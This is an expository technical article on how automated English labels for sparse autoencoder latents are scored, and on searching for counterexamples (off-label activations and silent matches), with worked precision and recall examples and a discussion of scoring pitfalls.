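# Searching for counterexamples to the automated labels of sparse dictionary latents

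## Dictionary latents and the labels written for them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is a latent (often called a feature), a unit that takes a value of zero or more at every token of a text. One autoencoder may have thousands or millions of latents, too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have a second language model write a short label for each, such as "legal terms and court case references". The label is in effect a claim about which text activates the latent. Researchers have begun to search for counterexamples: passages that activate the latent although the label does not cover them, and passages that fit the label but leave the latent at zero. What a counterexample proves depends largely on how the latent and its label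 were produced.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. The layers revise these vectors in turn, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The model's designers choose the length of the vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers from two small open Pythia models.

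The simplest way to interpret such a vector would be one number at a time. Researchers have tried this where the numbers are the outputs of individual neurons, often with disappointing results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

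One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. These nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so a strong signal along one registers faintly along many others. The interference does little harm when few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore stress that superposition helps only when each concept is rarely active.

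If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions in which nearly all the weights are zero, and the interpreter has to recover the directions and the weights. There are thousands of weights and only a few hundred numbers to infer them from, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit, but very few of those sets consist almost entirely of zeros. Finding the sparsest set exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Bricken and colleagues used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder. They chose it partly because it can be trained on billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might extract structure from the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

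### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The standard version has two steps and a training objective. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, write them as follows:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of one token. The encoder matrix $W_E$ has one row per latent, and the dot product of $x$ with a row measures how far $x$ points in that row's direction. The encoder bias $b_E$ then adds a constant for each latent, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which gives $h$, the list of latent values. A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero.

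The decoder converts the latent values back into an activation vector. Its matrix $W_D$ has one column per latent, a direction in the space of activation vectors. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector $b_D$. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ small. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latent values times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Each decoder column has a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could make the penalty almost vanish by shrinking every latent value and stretching every column to compensate.

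Suppose no other latent shares a given latent's decoder direction. Let $r$ be the size of the activation vector's component along that direction, and let $h$ be the latent's value. The latent's share of the loss is $(r-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest at $h = r - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $r$ is less than $\lambda/2$. So the penalty lowers the value of every active latent and sets the weak ones to zero. A real encoder only approximates this optimum, and its latents overlap, but the tendency is the same.

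Dictionaries differ widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. Sparsity is usually measured as the average number of latents active on a token, which Karvonen and colleagues put at 20 to 200 in typical research. Later designs often drop the penalty and enforce sparsity more directly. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets to zero any value below a learned threshold for each latent. A transcoder has much the same parts but learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing its input.

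Each latent is a direction that helps reconstruct the model's activations with few latents active at once. The loss has no term for meaning, so someone has to find out after training what kind of text activates the latent.

### From a corpus to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for automated labeling. Working at OpenAI before sparse autoencoders were in common use, they labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They ran that model on 50,000 texts, gave the much larger GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, and asked it for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Researchers later used almost the same procedure for latents.

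*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built for latents. It begins by running the language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recording where each latent is active. The choice of corpus affects how many latents fire. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the latents never fired on that sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%.

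Next, for each latent, the pipeline extracts 40 contexts of 32 tokens in which the latent is active. It marks the active tokens and lists their activation strengths after each context. It sends these to the explainer, the model that writes the label (here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B), and instructs it to describe concisely what the marked text has in common. Given fragments about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat, the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. At the prices Paulo and colleagues quote, labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

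Because the contexts are only 32 tokens long, a latent that depends on something said two pages earlier will look patternless. Other latents are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the text before those words follows no simple pattern.

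### Three ways to score a label

There are so many labels that checking them also has to be automatic. The general approach is to give a label to a model, called the scorer, and measure how well the scorer can use it to predict where the latent fires.

Bills and colleagues did this by simulation. The scorer receives the label and a passage and predicts the activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted values $s_t$ and the true values $h_t$ over the tokens $t$:

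$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(h_t - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (h_t - \bar{h})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A perfect prediction gives 1 and a useless one gives about 0. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a random sample would contain hardly any activity to predict. Researchers therefore usually score on a "top-and-random" mix of passages that activate the latent most and passages drawn at random. Cunningham and colleagues list labels and scores for the first five latents of one of their dictionaries. A label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. In earlier work on neurons, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL got a label that scored 0.8 or more. In their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*,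 Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call simulation the most widespread type of automatic test, but they object that a high score may reflect the scorer's own pattern-matching as much as the quality of the label.

Detection requires less of the scorer, which receives whole passages along with the label and picks out those on which the latent is active, without having to say at which token. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI described a version with 70 passages per latent. The group sorted the activating passages by activation strength, divided them into ten equal bands and drew five from each, then added 20 random passages on which the latent was inactive. Because the two kinds of passage are unequal in number, the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on each kind.

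Fuzzing uses only passages that activate the latent. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the tokens that the label describes. EleutherAI again used 70 passages, seven from each band of activation strength. In five of each seven, the marked tokens had activated the latent, and in the other two they were chosen at random from tokens that had not. A label that names the right word but ignores its context can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

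Detection and fuzzing are appealing largely because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 contexts each, with Llama as the scorer, costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and about $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Detection and fuzzing scores also agree with human ratings about as well as simulation scores do. When people rated 81 labels against about 700 contexts, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

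### The SAEBench recipe

Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection in SAEBench, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. They sample 1,000 latents per autoencoder and search 2 million tokens of text for activations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who scored 90 autoencoders this way, spell the recipe out. It works with windows of 21 tokens and divides them like this:

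| Kind of window | For writing the label | For scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Around the latent's highest activations | 10 | 2 |
| Sampled in proportion to activation, below those peaks | 5 | 2 |
| Random text | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The activation threshold is 1% of the highest value in the top windows. In the 15 windows for the explainer, marks surround every token above that threshold, and the explainer returns a short description. The scorer then receives the description and the other 14 windows, shuffled and without marks, and lists the ones on which it expects the latent to fire. A window counts as active if at least one of its tokens exceeds the threshold. The score is plain accuracy,

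$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if the latent is active on window $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_m$ is the scorer's answer, and the bracket is worth 1 when the two agree. If none of the random windows happens to activate the latent, a scorer that lists no windows at all gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71.

### What the recipe leaves out

Ten of the explainer's 15 windows come from the top of the latent's range, and the sampling of the other five also favours strong activations. The latent may respond to different text at weaker activations. Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that responds mostly to apostrophes, overwhelmingly so at high activations, but also to other punctuation at lower ones. An explainer shown only the strongest activations would label it "apostrophes". Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top activations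 alone with labels written from the whole range. The top-only labels were more specific and better at ruling out text on which the latent is inactive, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. Sampling the whole range can produce labels so broad that they convey little.

Scoring labels against random text is a problem because latents are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a given latent is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so ten random windows will seldom contain anything resembling what it responds to. EleutherAI called randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision", meaning that they barely test whether a label is too broad. OpenAI had similarly acknowledged that even its high-scoring neuron labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the labels only describe a correlation.

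EleutherAI's example is a latent that fires on the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes before it. If the explainer labels it "the word stop", the four activating windows all contain the word and the ten random ones almost certainly do not, so the label scores 14 out of 14. Showing that the label is wrong requires a passage that uses "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, such as one about a bus stop, and the recipe has no step that would supply one.

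## What counts as a counterexample to a label

If a latent is inactive on a passage about a bus stop, the passage refutes the label "the word stop" only if the label is meant to cover every use of the word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger et al., 2023) uses this strict reading. Each label $E$ has a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$, and the label means that the neuron is active on every string in the set and on no others. In one of the paper's examples, "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The paper studies neurons, but the definition applies unchanged to latents.

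There is always another way to refer to a year, so the set of texts that fit the years label is infinite, and a test has to use a finite sample, $Q$. The sample includes texts from inside the set and texts from outside it, such as "pizza". Choosing them requires decisions about what the label means. Whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 varies with context, and Huang and colleagues had to stipulate that it does.

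### Off-label activations and silent matches

Let $a(q)$ be the latent's highest value over the tokens of a text $q$, and let $\theta$ be the activation threshold, which Huang and colleagues set at zero. Two kinds of text contradict the claim. An off-label activation is a text that is outside the set but activates the latent, so $q \notin [\![E]\!]$ and $a(q) > \theta$. A silent match is a text that is in the set but does not activate the latent, so $q \in [\![E]\!]$ and $a(q) \le \theta$. The bus stop passage is a silent match.

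The amount of text a judge assesses at once can affect what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a latent labeled "the word stop" fires on "quit" but not on "stop" in a passage containing both words. If the judge assesses the whole passage, it counts as a success because it fits the label and activates the latent. If the judge assesses each word separately, both words are counterexamples, since the latent fires on a word that doesn't fit the label and fails to fire on one that does. Huang and colleagues judged words and short phrases, whereas detection scoring uses whole passages.

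A search for either kind of counterexample is an optimization problem:

$$\text{off-label activation:}\quad \max_{q \,\notin\, [\![E]\!]} a(q) \quad \text{subject to } F(q) \le \tau$$

$$\text{silent match:}\quad \min_{q \,\in\, [\![E]\!]} a(q) \quad \text{subject to } F(q) \le \tau$$

Here $F(q)$ is the average cross-entropy per token of the text under a language model, which is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish, and $\tau$ is the limit that the researcher sets. No single paper states the problem in this form. The formulas summarize the shared aim of methods that search a corpus, ask a language model to write candidates, or change a text token by token. A real search meets the constraints only roughly, because a person or a model has to judge whether each candidate belongs to the set.

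The minimization also has a definite end, because a latent's value cannot fall below zero. It is finished once it finds a text that fits the label but leaves the latent at zero. Off-label activations vary in strength, so a search for them can always try for a stronger one.

### Precision and recall

Counting both kinds of counterexample over the sample $Q$ gives two scores for a label:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > \theta\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!]\}|}$$

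$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > \theta\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > \theta\}|}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the latent is active, so it falls when a text fits but the latent is inactive. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label, so it falls when the latent activates on a text that doesn't fit. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

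Suppose a researcher tests the label "the word stop" on 1,000 passages and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 40 | 60 (silent matches) | 100 |
| Passage does not fit | 10 (off-label activations) | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40/100, or 0.40, recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.53. The label's predictions are still correct for 930 of the 1,000 passages, an accuracy of 0.93, because most passages neither contain the word nor activate the latent.

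A label can score perfectly on precision or recall and badly on the other. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron in an image model that is active on pets, and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Someone who searched only for off-label activations would never find a counterexample to "animal", or to an even broader label such as "picture".

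### The same words with opposite meanings

Huang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) all treat the label as a predictor and the unit's activity as the truth to predict. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, describes over-broad labels as having good recall and poor precision. Paulo and colleagues also treat the label as a predictor, but report sensitivity, the share of activating texts that the scorer recognizes from the label, and specificity, the share of non-activating texts that it rejects.

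Other researchers treat the latent as a detector and the concept as the truth. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define specificity as the probability that the concept is present given that the latent fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires given that the concept is present. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "specificity" in the same sense. As a result, "sensitivity" means the label's recall in one paper and its precision in another. With precision and recall reserved for the label, the names translate as follows:

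| Share | In the "stop" example | Name when the label is the predictor | Name when the latent is the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages that fit the label | 40/50 | Recall; sensitivity for Paulo and colleagues | Specificity for Anthropic |
| Fitting passages that activate the latent | 40/100 | Precision | Sensitivity for Anthropic |
| Inactive passages that do not fit the label | 890/950 | Specificity for Paulo and colleagues | – |

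The meaning of "false positive" also depends on whether the label or the latent is treated as the predictor. If the label is the predictor, a false positive is text that matches the label but doesn't activate the latent, which Huang and colleagues call a Type I error. If the latent is the predictor, a false positive is text that activates the latent but doesn't match the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for yet another quantity, how reliably a latent fires on text similar to its activating examples, which doesn't involve a written label.

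### An audit of 300 neuron labels

Huang and colleagues applied their definitions to labels that OpenAI had generated for GPT-2 XL neurons. They counted about 1,700 labels with an original simulation score of at least 0.8 (OpenAI had reported about 1,000) and drew 300 of these at random.

For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on that word or phrase. For recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each sequence fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it reads tokens rather than letters, so they used a program instead for labels about spelling. They also removed sentences that fitted a label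 on one reading but not another.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the labels did carry information. But on average, about a third of the words that fit a label left its neuron inactive, and half of what activated the neuron fell outside the label. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so the score could not be used to pick out the faithful labels among these top-scoring ones. The score may still be informative across all neurons, because this sample included only labels that had scored 0.8 or more, and correlations tend to be weak in such a narrow range.

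Precision was 0.78 for labels about form, such as spelling, and 0.62 for the rest. Most recall errors involved text with no clear relation to the label, though this text often formed a coherent concept of its own. Some errors involved opposites. Huang and colleagues checked 100 labels with recall errors by hand and found at least six neurons that also responded to antonyms. For instance, a neuron labeled for the word "below" fired on "above". For another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact". The neuron's activations were distributed similarly on both halves of the pairs.

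These neurons came from a 2019 model, and GPT-4 wrote their labels in 2023. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because neurons respond to unrelated things, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.50 are not estimates for latents. The reason the original scores missed the errors still applies to latents.

### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of each year, the label's precision is 0.5. The original score used ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five drawn at random. The top five all contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. The error can only affect the score if "2001" turns up in one of the random five. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the probability of that is

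$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

Suppose one passage in a thousand contains "2001". The test then has about a 0.5% chance of including such a passage, so the half-wrong label will almost always pass without being tested on a case that could expose it. Adding random passages helps slowly. With 100, the chance is still under 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. If only one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", reaching 95% takes about 30,000.

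A random validation set can also miss off-label activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation set will probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" correctly predicts "inactive" on every token, as would almost any other label. For a latent that fires on nearly all text, a random sample instead contains no inactive text on which the label could fail.

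A sample that adds top activations to random ones can still miss an over-broad label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well various scores detect such labels. They took units with known concepts from vision and language models, marked random extra inputs as fitting until each concept covered twice as many inputs as it should, and checked whether the score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score and correlation over a uniform sample each fell for more than 99% of units. Correlation over a top-and-random sample fell for only 60%, AUC for 59%, and balanced accuracy for 54%, while recall never fell. AUC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is the score that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a comparison of labeling pipelines, uses for both detection and fuzzing.

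Scores like these are weak here because activations are rare. Suppose a latent is active on 100 passages out of a million, and its label fits those 100 and 100 others. The label's precision is 0.5, but it correctly excludes 999,800 of the 999,900 inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. The 100 inactive passages that fit the label barely lower this score because nearly all the other inactive passages are easy to exclude. To find such counterexamples, a test has to draw its negative examples from passages that fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

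### Existence, rate and search effort

Someone who reports a counterexample may be claiming that one exists, that counterexamples make up a certain share of ordinary text, or that they are easy to find. Each claim needs different evidence.

If a label is read as claiming that its latent activates on all and only the texts it describes, one genuine counterexample makes it false. This can be a matching text that doesn't activate the latent or a non-matching text that does. Hardly any short English description of a latent could meet this standard, and a label with a precision of 0.999 fails it just as one with a precision of 0.1 does. A single counterexample matters most when someone relies on there being no exceptions. If a latent labeled "harmful requests" is to serve as an alarm, a single harmful request that doesn't activate it is worth knowing about, however rare such requests are.

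A rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of text. Precision is the probability that the latent is active on a text drawn from that distribution, given that the text fits the label, and it changes when the distribution does. In the example of the two years, precision is 0.5 if the test uses each year equally often and 0.75 in a corpus where "2000" appears three times as often as "2001". Likewise, the 0.64 that Huang and colleagues report is a precision over words that GPT-3.5 generated when given the label, and another model or a corpus might have supplied a different mix.

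Search effort is the number of candidates tried, or the computing time spent, before a counterexample appeared. It is informative when the same search runs on several labels with the same budget, because a label that fails after 20 candidates is then worse than one that survives 20,000. A powerful enough search will find counterexamples to most labels, so a counterexample is hard to interpret unless the search effort is reported with it.

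Failed searches are even harder to interpret. If a researcher draws 3,000 texts at random from those that fit the label and the latent is active on every one, then it is very probably inactive on fewer than one in 1,000 fitting texts. (When $n$ random draws contain no inactive cases, the upper 95% limit on their share is about $3/n$.) A failed guided search gives no such limit, because there may have been no counterexamples to find or the search may have covered the wrong texts.

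### Why search results cannot be counted

The share of failures among the texts a search returns measures only how well the search works, even if random texts are mixed in. Suppose two labels each fit a million texts in some corpus. The latent for label A is active on 990,000 of them, a precision of 0.99, and the latent for label B is active on 500,000, a precision of 0.5. A good search for 50 silent matches, which are texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent, will find 50 for each label. Precision computed from those texts alone is zero for both labels. Adding 50 random texts that fit the label raises it to about 0.5 for label A and 0.25 for label B.

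Estimating a label's recall or precision requires a random sample from the right group of texts. For recall, that group is the texts on which the latent is active. A program can record all of them by running the language model and its autoencoder over the corpus, and the judge then needs to read only a random 100. For precision, the group is the texts that fit the label, and a judge has to read texts to find them. If one passage in 10,000 fits, a judge has to read about a million random passages to collect 100 that do. Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the scorer.

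A language model can write the fitting texts instead, which takes less compute, but this measures precision only on the texts that model writes. As Anthropic points out, a model that filters a corpus only has to recognize the concept, while a model that writes examples has to produce all the concept's uses in the right proportions. Written examples also can't be used to measure recall, because they all fit the label.

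Importance sampling lets a researcher aim a sample at likely counterexamples and still estimate how often they occur in randomly drawn texts. The result for each text $q$ gets the weight $p(q)/r(q)$, where $p(q)$ is the probability of drawing the text at random and $r(q)$ is the probability of drawing it under the aimed sampling. The researcher must know this ratio for every sampled text.

Suppose a million texts fit a label, and a fast classifier flags 10,000 of them as likely silent matches. A researcher samples 100 flagged and 100 unflagged texts, and finds 80 silent matches in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. That is 81 out of 200, or about 40%. But the flagged group is only 1% of the million texts, so the correct estimate of the overall rate is $0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 1.8%. This estimate depends heavily on the single silent match in the unflagged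 sample, so a careful researcher would draw more texts from that group.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling to choose which images to show human raters judging labels for neurons in image classifiers. This took about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling to reach a similar error, since a small uniform sample often contained no image of the concept. Their method gives every image some chance of selection, because importance weights cannot correct for inputs that could never be sampled. The weights also cannot correct for the choices of an optimizer that changes a text token by token, because its probability of arriving at any particular text is unknown and it often arrives at texts that no corpus contains.

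The judge's errors can also produce most of the apparent counterexamples. The raters in that study were wrong 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose a concept appears in one text in 1,000 and a judge with that error rate reads 10,000 random texts. The judge marks about nine of the ten texts that contain the concept, but also marks about 1,300 of the other 9,990 by mistake. Even if the latent were a perfect detector, the test would show about 1,300 silent matches, all false. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. Even with a reliable judge, a counterexample doesn't show whether the label or the latent is at fault.

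### Vague labels

The definition assumes that every text is either in the set or out of it, but real labels often leave this unclear. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If this covers question marks, a question mark that leaves the unit inactive is a silent match. If it covers only periods, a question mark that activates the unit is an off-label activation. Either response to a question mark is therefore a counterexample under one of the two readings. More than 30% of OpenAI's neuron labels contain the phrase "related to". Similar wording in the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta is included.

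Researchers can reasonably leave out of the test any texts for which the label doesn't settle whether it applies, as Huang and colleagues did, provided they report how many there were. A label that leaves many texts undecided has a fault that precision and recall don't measure.

The alternative to an English label is one that a program can check, so that whether a text fits the label is exact. Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, which writes labels as short token patterns with wildcards. Given a text that activates the latent, the method finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation, then replaces tokens one at a time to see which matter. For one latent, the resulting pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05, because token patterns can express only simple regularities. Huang and colleagues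 also lean towards formal labels, perhaps written in a programming language, because they think English loses its main advantage if people need training to read English labels correctly.

### Weak activations

Whether a text is a counterexample can depend on the threshold $\theta$. Templeton and colleagues studied a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this latent is active, and that naming latents after their strongest examples therefore gives a false sense of security.

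Raising the threshold removes the off-label activations but creates silent matches, which are passages that fit the label but where the latent no longer counts as active. Suppose the latent is active on 1,000 passages, strongly on 100 and weakly on 900. All 100 of the strong passages mention the bridge, as do 300 of the weak ones, and no other passages mention it. With the threshold at zero, recall is 400/1,000, or 0.4, and precision is 1. With the threshold just below the strong activations, the same label for the same latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/400, or 0.25, because the 300 weak mentions have become silent matches.

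A report of a counterexample should give the activation threshold and the strength of the activation, for example as a share of the latent's maximum. A text that the label doesn't cover is a much more serious problem if it activates the latent at 90% of its maximum than if it activates it at 2%.

Precision and recall ignore how strongly a latent activates, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For 80 synthetic latents, Zhang and Wang compared a correct label with one that swapped the text causing high activation and the text causing medium activation. Both labels correctly described when the latent was active. Tests that used only on/off values scored the correct label higher for at most 22 of the latents, while a test in which the scorer ranked texts by activation scored it higher for all 80.

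### Labels that are lists

The definition allows a label to describe more than one thing. Oikarinen and colleagues model a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts as an "or" of those concepts. For the latent that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" has perfect precision and recall, so no search will find a counterexample to it. The label "Socrates" alone has perfect precision, but its recall depends on the corpus. If nine in ten activating texts mention Los Angeles rather than Socrates, its recall is 0.1.

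Someone can rescue any label by appending "or" and a description of the new text each time a search finds an off-label activation, and recall will never fall. The label then becomes a list of everything the search has found, which could be accurate without explaining what the latent represents. Paulo and colleagues note that existing scores ignore a label's length, though they think shorter labels are generally more useful.

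Activations that look like a list of unrelated things sometimes follow a single pattern that the label misdescribes. Huang and colleagues found a neuron labeled "days of the week" that also activated for "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them. It did not activate for days of the week without "on" in front. A label such as "days and internet platforms after the word 'on'" would account for both kinds of counterexample.

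## Counterexamples already present in a corpus

The easiest place to look for counterexamples is existing text. Once a program has recorded where a latent is active in a corpus, the record includes every off-label activation in that corpus. The silent matches are among the inactive passages, which are thousands of times more numerous, so finding them requires a way to select passages that look as if they should activate the latent.

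### Weak activations

Explainers work mostly from a latent's strongest activations, so the simplest search is to read the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from about 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. Someone who checked the label "Arabic script" against only the strongest activations would estimate its recall at nearly 1, but its recall over all activations is 0.81.

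A graded sample avoids this by dividing the activations into bands by strength and drawing passages from each. How the researcher draws the bands determines how to average their results. Suppose the bands cover equal ranges of activation value and hold, from weakest to strongest, 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the latent's activations. If the label fits 30%, 70%, 95% and 100% of the passages in them, the plain average is 0.74, but the label's recall is the average weighted by band size, which is 0.45. If each band instead holds the same number of activations, like the ten bands that EleutherAI used, the plain average equals the recall.

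Dictionary latents often look less interpretable in random activations than in showcase examples. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 16 million latents for GPT-4. They wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they found, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

### The choice of corpus

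A search can only find counterexamples that the corpus contains. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons and combinations of neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. They looked up the sentences that activated each one most in several corpora. The top sentences from one corpus often seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another corpus seemed to share a different one. Each theme looked convincing to someone who had seen only that corpus. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the fact that any common corpus covers a narrow slice of possible English. They recommended testing a hypothesis about a neuron on more than one dataset.

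This suggests an easy test that needs no new text. A label written from one corpus can be checked against the top activations from another, and if the label is right, it should fit both. The test applies to latents as well as neurons, though the finding about BERT doesn't show how often latents would fail it.

The corpus also affects scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied the labeling pipeline in four ways on two models and concluded that scores don't reflect stable properties of the latents, although comparisons between papers assume they do. Chen (2026), summarizing that work in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reports that the choice of corpus and the draw of examples affected scores more than the autoencoder's architecture did, and changed which latents scored highest.

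Some apparent counterexamples come from a mistake in computing the activations, such as leaving out the special marker that began each text when the autoencoder was trained. Many autoencoders were trained with such a marker. When Chen recomputed activations for GPT-2 small without it, the median correlation per latent with the published values was 0.08, against 0.98 with the marker. The first token of a text has an unusually large activation vector, and without the marker the first real word takes its place. A median of 84% of the total latent activity then fell on that word. A researcher who made this mistake while looking for off-label activations would find many on the first word of each passage.

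### Matching token patterns

Reading passages is slow because someone has to judge each one against an English label. Gao and colleagues instead used the token patterns of Neuron to Graph, the method introduced earlier, because a program can find every match for such a pattern in a corpus. They built each latent's pattern from up to 16 randomly drawn texts that activated it. A position became a wildcard if the latent stayed active when a meaningless padding token replaced the token there. They also added a padding token at the front to test whether the pattern depended on its position in the text.

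Recall is the fraction of activating texts that the pattern matches, measured on another 16 texts that were not used to build it. Precision is the fraction of texts matching the pattern in which the latent is active. Sixteen texts give only a rough estimate of recall for any one latent. For example, nine matches out of 16 is a recall of 0.56, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.80. Averages over many latents are less noisy.

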